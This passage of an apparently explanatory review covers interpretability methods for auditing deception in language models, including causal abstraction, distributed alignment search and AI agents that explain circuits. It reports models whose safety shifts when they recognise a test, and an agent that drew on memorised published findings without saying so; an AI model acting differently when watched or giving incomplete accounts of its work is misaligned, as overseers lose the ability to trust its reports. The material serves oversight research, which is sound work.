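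This would be useful to an auditor looking for *K*, *R* or *U* because it shows that the heads contribute to deception in several settings, but it doesn't show which of the three the heads represent. The only prediction tested is that deception becomes less likely, which would be true whether the heads represented the opponent's ignorance, the payoff or a general tendency to say false things.

Refusal has clearer labels than deception, although Smith and colleagues note that models differ in whether they consider a request carefully or react to a superficial trigger. A 2026 survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, cites 2024 work by Andy Arditi and colleagues that identified specific components responsible for refusals. Auditing refusal suits a claim about misuse, such as that the model will not help to make a weapon, but it gives little evidence about whether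 the model would mislead its operators.

The auditor knows which prompts are tests, but labelling test recognition also requires knowing whether the model noticed the test while it was answering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* points out that asking the model afterwards does not reveal this, for much the same reason that a later answer does not reveal an earlier secret choice. The paper therefore trains a model to produce a marker whenever it recognises a test.

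Steering experiments suggest that recognising a test affects safety-relevant behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers along a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. This changed the success rate of attempts to extract harmful answers by 7.5 percentage points. Steering towards "ordinary use" made the model safer and steering towards "test" made it less safe, while random directions had no such effect.

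*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) objects to this kind of evidence because a steering direction for one property may overlap with the direction for refusal. If steering changes both test recognition and safety behaviour, recognition might have caused the change in behaviour, or steering might have acted on refusal directly. A high-level model with separate variables for recognition and refusal would let an auditor test the two explanations. The auditor could swap the recognition variable while holding refusal at its original value, and check whether the response still changes.

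An auditor could use some of these narrower variables as parts of the high-level model. Tests of what a text says about the world could help locate *K*, and tests of who saw what could help locate *R*. The experiments do not yet show that the AI model's estimate of what its listener knows changes what it says, which is the connection that makes the rule deceptive.

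## Who proposes the candidate algorithm: researchers and AI agents

An interchange test can show that the four-variable model of deception is wrong, but someone still has to propose a better one. For most published explanations, the candidate algorithm came from a researcher who already knew how to do the task.

People can propose a procedure for two-digit addition because they have mastered it, but they cannot do the same for a network that predicts how proteins fold, a problem they do not fully understand (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026, *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*). No systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test, and earlier researchers thought up a few candidates by hand (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*).

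Researchers can also start from the network, without a candidate algorithm. They first look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour. They still have to come up with an explanation of what each component of the circuit does.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example of this approach is a circuit Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2022. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

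The circuit contains 26 attention heads in several groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others stop later heads from attending to "John". The last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the end of the sentence. Together, the heads find the name that occurs twice and output the other one.

This seems obvious in hindsight, but someone who had seen only the sentence might have guessed that the model looks for the name that is not the subject of "gave", which gives the same answer.

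*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) describes how researchers usually do this work. They look at which words each attention head attends to, and replace a head's output with the output it produced on another prompt. They search large volumes of results for patterns, then write new prompts to check their ideas. Analysing a single circuit has typically taken several people a long time.

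Haklay and colleagues collected six published analyses that describe what each component does. Two concern indirect objects, in different models. The others cover comparing numbers, completing acronyms, recalling the colour of an object and tracking which object is in which box. A person can describe a procedure for each of these tasks, and a program can generate prompts and check the answers. These properties make the tasks attractive to researchers, but the published successes therefore provide little evidence about a behaviour like deception, which has no agreed high-level model.

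### Several algorithms can fit one behaviour

Even for a simple task, the obvious algorithm may not be the only one that fits. XOR, for example, outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, *A* and *B*, is 1. A network could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if only the first condition is true. Or it could check whether only *A* is 1 and whether only *B* is 1, then output 1 if either condition is true.

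| *A* | *B* | At least one | Both | *A* only | *B* only | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms get every row right, so their outputs can't distinguish them. Interchange interventions should be able to, because the algorithms have different intermediate variables. Méloux and colleagues tested this on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which had learned XOR perfectly. For each of two candidate algorithms, they searched every subset of neurons for possible locations of the intermediate variables. Both candidates reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, each at several locations.

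One reason, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, is that IIA depends only on the high-level model's output, not on its variables, mechanisms or causal graph.

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that it doesn't matter if several explanations pass, as long as each predicts what the network does or helps people control it. This is reasonable for XOR, which has four possible inputs, but less reassuring for a frontier model, because two algorithms that agree on every tested input may disagree on an untested one. An auditor therefore needs both a favoured candidate and its serious rivals, and causal-abstraction validation supplies neither.

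### HyVE, an agent that explains circuits

AI agents can now do part of this work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called HyVE ("Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"). It takes a few examples of a network's inputs and outputs, plus a circuit that someone has already located, and explains the circuit one component at a time.

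One of the test networks reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that were "x". For the string c, x, a, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. The circuit has two components: an MLP, which is a block that processes each position separately, and an attention head. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its underlying model, HyVE explained the MLP in four steps:

1. Observe. The agent planned what to measure, then wrote and ran code to record the MLP's output for different letters. The outputs for "x" were far from those for other letters, at a distance of about 2.65. The outputs for the other letters were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart.
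2. Hypothesise. It proposed that the MLP detects whether the current letter is "x".
3. Validate. It replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for another letter, and then did the reverse. The network's answers shifted almost completely, with normalised effects of about 0.97 and 0.99.
4. Explain. It gave the component one of five role labels ("indicator") and wrote a short description. After doing the same for the attention head, it described the whole task as computing a running fraction.

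When a test refutes a hypothesis, the agent returns to the second step and takes the failed hypothesis into account. It gets three attempts for each component and is instructed to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation. It sees the five role labels only at the end, so that they do not constrain its hypotheses.

Khan and colleagues needed circuits whose workings they already knew in order to score the agent. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 small circuits with 163 components in total, an average of fewer than two each. Each circuit began as a short program in RASP, a language for describing what a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) can compute. Other researchers had then trained a network to carry out each program in such a way that they knew which components did which steps.

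| Measure, from 0 to 1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role label | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of role description | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without an error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Scores on the role labels overstate the agent's ability, because one label fits 72 of the 163 components and an agent that always chose it would score 0.44. The written descriptions are closer to what an auditor would use. Two AI judges graded each description, giving half credit if it was partly correct, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. No model scored above 0.59 on the descriptions.

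### Why validation was the weak step

Khan and colleagues examined 17 components by hand to see where the agent went wrong. With the three commercial models, its hypotheses nearly always followed from what it had observed, scoring 1.94 out of 2 on average. Its plans for testing them scored lower, at 1.71 with GPT-5.4, 1.41 with Gemini and 1.24 with Claude. However, the human raters agreed only moderately about what counts as a sound plan.

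A good plan also needs working code. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, though it often carried out a weaker test. Many errors were mundane, such as arrays of the wrong shape or misused library functions.

One attention head in the "x"-counting network averages the MLP's signal over all positions so far. One plan for testing this was to replace the head's output with its mean and check whether the fraction came out wrong. This test is weak because it would show only that the head matters. The fraction would also come out wrong if the head attended mostly to the positions with an "x". One of the descriptions that Khan and colleagues graded made that incorrect claim about the head and got half credit.

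The high grounding scores don't prove that the agents were good at finding the right algorithm, because a hypothesis that follows from an observation can still be wrong. A version of HyVE that skipped validation and kept its first hypothesis gives a better indication. It described the task correctly 60 per cent of the time with GPT-5.4, 65 per cent with Claude and 69 per cent with Gemini, so the agents often guess correctly before they test anything, at least on small textbook tasks. Validation added between 3 and 14 percentage points.

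This makes it easy for an agent to skip the causal test. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did but intervened on the network in only 15 of them. In 12 it observed activations without intervening, and in 4 it worked out the answer from the examples without loading the network. An auditor who read only the final descriptions could not tell which ones had causal evidence behind them.

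Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, using a circuit that adds three numbers. They chose 10 components and deliberately included some that seem important but have little causal effect. Human raters judged the descriptions:

| Underlying model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

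Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, but here it often mistook a correlation with the answer for a cause. Success on small artificial circuits may therefore be a poor guide to which agent an auditor should trust on a real model.

The validation loop worked well for one of the heads. The agent first proposed that this head was the main carrier of the third number. Disabling the head did not reduce accuracy, so the agent rejected that idea and proposed that the head was a backup. When the agent disabled the head together with two others that carry the same number, accuracy fell further than when it disabled only those two.

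In all these experiments, someone else had located the circuit. *S^3martCirc* (2026) describes a method that combines searching for a circuit with interpreting its parts, on the grounds that each task depends on the other. An auditor of a frontier model would need to do both.

### What an agent already knows

Khan and colleagues left the indirect-object circuit out of their benchmark because AI models may already know the answer. Haklay and colleagues had found this problem in a similar agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent had to explain the components of six published circuits, and at first it seemed competitive with the human researchers.

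They then asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, without letting it run experiments. It listed individual heads by layer and number and described their functions. It had never mentioned recognising the task during its earlier analysis. Most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and they contained mistakes even though it knew the published findings. A reader of its reports would have had little reason to suspect that it was drawing on memory.

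Claude could also guess well without having memorised the answer. For the task of tracking objects in boxes, it suggested an algorithm much like the published one. The few well-studied tasks of this kind each have only a few plausible algorithms, so a good guess may look like a discovery.

To test how much the experiments contributed, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the agent's measurements on the indirect-object task. Performance hardly changed until scrambled data made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, then fell substantially, so the agent did not rely on memory alone. Below that level, the agent might have used memory to make up for the scrambled data, or it might have been good at interpreting noisy measurements.

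The published explanations also have faults. One paper labelled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that disagreed with the published label would lose marks, perhaps unfairly.

Haklay and colleagues suggest a score that doesn't need a human answer for comparison. If an agent says that two heads have the same function, the experimenter can swap their weights and see whether the model's output changes. On four of the five tasks they tested, groupings with better swap scores also tended to match the human experts' groupings. But the score only tests whether the heads belong together, not whether the agent has described their function correctly.

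An agent's memory of the literature is a bigger problem when scoring the agent than when using it, since a human analyst would also be expected to know the literature. The danger is that an auditor sees an agent do well on famous circuits and expects it to do equally well on a mechanism no one has described before.

### Deriving the algorithm from the network

A more ambitious approach is to compute the high-level model directly from the network, so that nobody has to propose one.

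Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate a trained transformer into a program. The translation is exact if the network's repeated normalising step behaves linearly. This program is far too long to read, so they remove every part that has little effect on the output and, where they can, replace what is left with simple named operations. They accept the shorter program if it matches the network's answers on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

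Huang and colleagues recovered readable programs from small models built like GPT-2, for tasks such as finding the most common symbol, copying a string and matching brackets. The method often succeeded on models that could handle inputs longer than those they were trained on, but failed on models that could not. The researchers suggest that the models it failed on use more entangled mechanisms that do not resemble a program. If similarly entangled mechanisms determine what information a frontier model gives its user, there may be no short algorithm to find.

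Saulus and colleagues provide a theory of when such a search can succeed. They assume that the low-level variables, such as neurons, influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. These factors are the variables of the high-level model. Write *A*<sub>ij</sub> = 1 if neuron *i* affects neuron *j*, *Q*<sub>ik</sub> = 1 if neuron *i* feeds into factor *k*, and *R*<sub>jk</sub> = 1 if factor *k* feeds into neuron *j*. With *m* factors,

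$$A_{ij} = \bigvee_{k=1}^{m} \left(Q_{ik} \land R_{jk}\right)$$

In words, one neuron affects another exactly when at least one factor connects them. Saulus and colleagues prove four results about systems with this structure:

- The model made up of the factors is a causal abstraction of the model made up of the neurons.
- The pattern *A* determines which neurons connect to which factors, apart from the order of the factors. This requires every factor to have two kinds of "anchor": a neuron that feeds only that factor, and a neuron that receives input only from that factor.
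- The values of the factors are recoverable up to a change of scale and starting point, if each factor is a linear function of the neurons that feed it and each has an anchor on its output side.
- The error of the learned abstraction has an upper limit that falls as the training objective improves, provided that the learned functions do not change too abruptly.

Recovering *A* from data also requires that every factor has at least two neurons feeding it, that there are no unmeasured common causes, and that the statistical dependencies in the data match the causal graph (a condition called faithfulness). The researcher must also know the number of factors.

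It is unclear whether transformers meet these conditions. Saulus and colleagues argue that anchors are plausible in a large network, because a few neurons may each serve a single concept even if most serve many. The other conditions are harder to defend. Nobody knows how many factors lie behind a frontier model's decisions. A network's activations are exact functions of its input, which can break faithfulness. Each layer of a transformer also adds its output to a shared state that all later layers read, so the layer's effects may not pass through a few narrow factors.

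In simulated systems with up to 128 variables and 8 factors, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when at least some mechanisms were linear, and 0.63 when none were. The method was not tested on a transformer.

Saulus and colleagues also tried their method on five small networks that had learned to tell whether a number is divisible by 6. A person would check divisibility by 2 and by 3. One learned factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, but the match with divisibility by 3 was only 0.32 on a measure that also detects non-linear relationships. The networks may have used another strategy, or the method may have missed the divisibility-by-3 variable. The researchers find the results difficult to interpret.

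This experiment also shows that interpreting the method's output still requires a hypothesis. The method returned three unlabelled factors, which the researchers could interpret only by comparing them with concepts they had already thought of. For an unfamiliar behaviour, a person or an agent would still have to work out what the factors mean.

### Is checking the harder problem?

AI agents have begun to choose their own hypotheses. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people set the topic and the criteria for success. One agent proposes explanations using a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms. Other agents run the experiments, check whether the conclusions hold when the data, method or model changes, and send failures back for revision.

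One of its projects is relevant to deception because it concerns the difference between what is true and what someone believes. The system studied questions in which a person holds a false belief, and proposed that separate attention heads handle answers about the facts and answers about the person's belief. In Pythia-1B, a small model, zeroing one head reduced accuracy about the belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy about the facts remained at 0.71. Zeroing three other heads reduced accuracy about the facts from 0.78 to 0.21. The agents showed that the two kinds of answer depend on different heads, but they used only ablations, which cannot identify the algorithm those heads implement.

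Agents remain weak at designing the experiments that would settle such questions. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on simulated systems in which the agent must find which variables directly affect an outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when it received data from properly controlled experiments, but in only 9 when the experiments left the other variables uncontrolled. Across all models, among the errors whose cause Liu and colleagues could identify, 94.5 per cent occurred because the agent drew conclusions before it had collected adequate evidence.

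When Liu and colleagues gave agents a budget 125 times larger, the agents' success rate rose from 17 to 78 per cent, mostly because they tried more candidates. Even then, they ran a controlled experiment in only 15 per cent of attempts. Written instructions led three models to run controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted, but they still did not match stronger models.

Developers have released stronger models since the HyVE experiments, and some results have improved more than others. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched a dictionary of 131,072 features to find the best one for a given concept, such as Portuguese text. Features are directions in a model's activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept.

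The AI agents that Tan and colleagues tested were much better at finding features that correlate with a concept than features that cause the model to express it. On finding features that respond to the right texts, the best agent scored 92.91, close to the human experts' 98.92. But when the researchers used the chosen features to steer the model's output towards the concept, the best agent's features scored 31.47 and the experts' scored 57.75. The agents could design comparisons that ruled out false leads, but they often misread their own measurements.

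Better tools for looking inside models may not close this gap on their own. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work by Karvonen and colleagues in which agents showed no clear gains from current tools such as activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The need for a human to propose candidates therefore looks temporary, at least for behaviours that resemble ones in the literature. HyVE cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit in fees for the three commercial models, so an auditor could afford many proposals. The evidence is much weaker for strategic deception in a frontier model, because the agents' successes come from small networks, simple tasks or single components. An agent that draws on 13,000 studies may still miss a mechanism that none of them describes.

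Checking candidate algorithms reliably is likely to remain a problem for longer than proposing them, and it becomes more pressing as candidates become easier to propose. Suppose an agent tries 20 wrong algorithms, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a weak test. The chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The auditor would need to know how many candidates the agent tried, and would have to retest the winner and its closest rivals on pairs of inputs not used in the search. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers. Without that record, an auditor could not tell whether an algorithm passed because it was correct or because the agent tried enough candidates for one to pass by chance.

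## Finding the model's internal variables without making the test trivial

Once an auditor has a candidate algorithm, they need to find where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. In the share-trading system, one of these is *R*, which represents whether the manager already knows about the tip. A search that is too rigid may miss *R* even if the network represents it, while one with too much freedom may find *R* even in an untrained network.

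Researchers at first looked for a model's internal variables by testing one group of neurons after another. This is slow, and it fails if the neurons that carry one variable also carry others. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to solve both problems.

### Rotate, swap, rotate back

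Geiger and colleagues explain the idea with a network that computes a logical AND. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2 \qquad\qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The high-level model stores each input in its own variable, then checks whether both are true.

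With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable gives the high-level model two true inputs, so it predicts "true". If *h*₁ carried the first variable, copying its value from the source, 0.60, should make the network output "true" as well. But the sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

The swap fails because the weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees recovers *x*₁ and *x*₂ as separate coordinates. If the experimenter swaps the first coordinate and then reapplies the 20-degree rotation, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as predicted.

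In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance and the activations have thousands of dimensions. DAS learns the rotation by repeating five steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activations at a chosen layer and word.
2. Rotate both sets of activations into new coordinates.
3. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run.
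5. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjust the rotation slightly to make the predicted output more likely.

The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed throughout. If the columns of a matrix *P* are the *k* learned directions, the swap changes the base activations *h*<sub>b</sub> to

$$h_b + PP^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

where *h*<sub>s</sub> are the source activations. Everything at right angles to those directions keeps its value from the base.

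Geiger and colleagues also tested DAS on a trained network that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike. For the algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results, DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00, while the best groups of neurons from a brute-force search reached 0.60. Both scores were measured on the same pairs of inputs that the search used, so they may overstate how well the methods work.

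A variable can score perfectly and still have the wrong label. In a version of BERT, DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A further search within that subspace split it almost perfectly, with an IIA of up to 0.98, into one part for each word's identity. The subspace held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. Likewise, a subspace labelled "the manager knows" might hold only the facts from which the network later infers what the manager knows.

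### Boundless DAS and the Alpaca study

With ordinary DAS, the experimenter has to choose *k*, the number of coordinates to swap, and may have to repeat the search for many values. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, developed Boundless DAS, which learns this number along with the rotation. Each coordinate *i* gets a weight between 0 and 1:

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - i}{\beta}\right)$$

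Here σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the boundaries of the variable's subspace. The weight is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. A coordinate with a weight of 0.3 takes 30 per cent of its value from the source and 70 per cent from the base. During training, β shrinks, which makes the boundaries sharper. At the end, the method rounds every weight to 0 or 1.

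Wu and colleagues used this method on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that was large for such work in 2023. They asked it to say "yes" only if a price lay between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. The team compared four algorithms that would all solve the task:

| What the algorithm computes first | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation (approximate) |
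|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits, stored as a single interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two algorithms clearly did better, and they are compatible because the second adds a check to the first. The other two show why a score should be compared with those of other algorithms, since an auditor who had tested only the midpoint algorithm might have taken 0.70 as decent partial support.

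The results also held on new inputs. The team trained one alignment map with the limits $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it with $2.51 and $5.51. The highest IIA was 0.94 with the original limits and 0.95 with the new ones. Maps for the two-check algorithm still reached 0.83 when the team put irrelevant text before the question, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". Where the search succeeded, each variable needed only 5 to 10 per cent of the dimensions.

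### How DAS compares with other methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing ways of finding causal variables. It covers multiple-choice questions, school science questions (ARC), two-digit addition, facts about cities and the indirect-object task. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and each is tested only on examples it answers correctly.

DAS competed with several simpler methods. One learns which individual neurons to swap. Another does the same with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates activations into a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. The simplest swaps the whole activation vector and learns nothing. These are some of the results, as percentages:

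| Variable and model | DAS: average over layers (best layer) | Selected neurons | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the right answer, ARC, Gemma-2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 43 (74) |
| The answer itself, ARC, Gemma-2 2B | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 63 (100) |
| A city's continent, Llama-3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 53 (62) |
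| The carried digit in addition, Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 35 (45) |
| The carried digit in addition, Gemma-2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 29 (35) |

On the tasks scored by IIA, DAS usually beat selected neurons by 3 to 18 points when averaged over layers, though its best single layer did not always score highest. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons overall, but unlike DAS, they can be learned without a high-level model.

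No method found the carried digit in Gemma, and the methods found only faint signs of it in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it non-linearly, so that no rotation can isolate it. An auditor who failed to find *R* would face the same two possibilities, and might be tempted to try a more flexible map.

### What a flexible map can do by itself

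Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map's flexibility, a perfect score is always available. Their theorem needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so each layer retains all the information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
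- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable in the algorithm its own place.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map that passes every interchange intervention. A map with unlimited power can identify the original input from the activations, because no two inputs share them. It can then compute the algorithm's variables itself, although the explanation attributes that computation to the network. After a swap, it can choose activations that make the network give the predicted answer.

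The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that untrained transformers almost certainly satisfy the second if their numbers have unlimited precision. The theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so the team also tried to train some, replacing the rotation in DAS with a small reversible neural network that can bend the activation space and then undo the bending exactly.

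In a network trained on the two-pairs task, linear maps found the algorithm in the early layers but scored much lower in the third. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the type of map. On an untrained network, the most complex map still reached an IIA above 0.80.

The team then tested four Pythia language models on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learn the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless reached an IIA of 1.00 on untrained versions of all four. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

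The largest of these models began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training and even before it began. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too may learn part of the task.

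One experiment did reveal a problem with the non-linear maps, which had low IIA when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The maps generalised to new sentences but not to new names, so randomly splitting similar prompts into training and test sets would have missed the problem.

### Directions that work but may not be in use

A linear map can mislead in another way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

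$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x) \qquad\qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only *h*₃ passes the signal on. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We swap the direction in which *h*₁ and *h*₂ rise together. The base and source differ along this direction because of *h*₁, but the swap changes both units and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is what a successful swap should produce, even though *h*₃ has not changed. The swap gives the expected output for every pair of inputs, so testing on new inputs would not reveal the problem.

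Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report a case in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that encodes the position of the repeated name in the indirect-object task. They learned one direction in a single layer's MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream, the shared state that every layer reads and adds to. They then removed the part of the MLP direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, which cannot affect the output, and the part of the residual-stream direction that a set of later weights maps to zero.

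| What they swapped | Reduction in the model's preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

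The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, but the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect in the matching test. Makelov and colleagues had other evidence that the residual-stream direction was genuine, and they do not reject subspace swaps in general.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same check to *h*₃, the unit that does carry the signal in the small network, and it failed too. After they removed the part of the *h*₃ direction that the output weights ignore, the swap moved the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. They argue that such cases are a property of distributed representations and that "illusion" is the wrong word for them.

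They also regard an IIA of 4 per cent as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer the other measure because several components often share a signal, and a few effects of 46.7 per cent could together change the answer. The reply points out that this measure can also exaggerate an effect. If an intervention reduces the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the model's preference but doesn't change its answer.

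In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way only has to reproduce the source's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

The reply shows that removing the disconnected part is not enough to determine whether a direction is genuine, and that requiring high IIA would have ruled out the MLP direction. But the arithmetic of the small network is still correct, and a high score in that network does not identify the unit that normally carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in that network, since rotating its hidden units would swap the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, the same swap would require mixing separate components.

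### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain a related puzzle, which is that a learned direction often changes the output more than a swap of the entire state that contains it. They prove that when an experimenter splits a state into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. The small copying network is linear, so the sum is exact:

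| Direction swapped, base 1 and source 5 | Change in output |
|---|---|
| *h*₃ | +4 |
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ rising together | +4 |
| *h*₁ rising while *h*₂ falls | −4 |
| Whole hidden state | +4 |

In a normal run, the second and third effects cancel. A search that rewards larger effects can pick directions that leave out the cancelling part. In this network, the best single direction would change the output by about 8.3, more than twice as much as the whole state would.

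DAS usually trains on cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding higher confidence in the predicted answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, at most of the places they tested inside language models, swapping the resulting directions had a larger effect than swapping the whole state. At some of these places, swapping the whole state had no significant effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to match the effect the network itself produces. They conclude that DAS's lead over whole-state swaps on CausalGym, an earlier benchmark, is an excess of this kind.

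If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, the direction is not necessarily spurious. This was also true of the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. But it does mean that a larger effect is not stronger evidence that a direction is genuine.

### Controls for an audit

The auditor should choose the type of map, its size and the layers to search before seeing any scores. Otherwise, they could keep adding flexibility until the candidate passes. A linear map is a reasonable default, but if it fails, the auditor can conclude only that the search found no linear representation of the variable. They could then try a non-linear map as a separate, declared test, with its own controls.

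The held-out inputs should differ in kind from the training inputs. For *R*, they might use new companies, new names and new ways of saying that the manager has seen the tip. This guards against a map that has memorised its training examples, but not against something like the dormant unit, which works on every input.

To check a learned direction, the auditor could compare the effect of swapping it with the effect of swapping the whole state. If the pairs differ only in *R*, swapping the whole state should have the same predicted effect as swapping *R*. If swapping the direction produces that effect but swapping the whole state does nothing, the auditor needs independent evidence that the network uses the direction. The comparison can't settle the question, because other parts of the state may offset a direction that the network does use.

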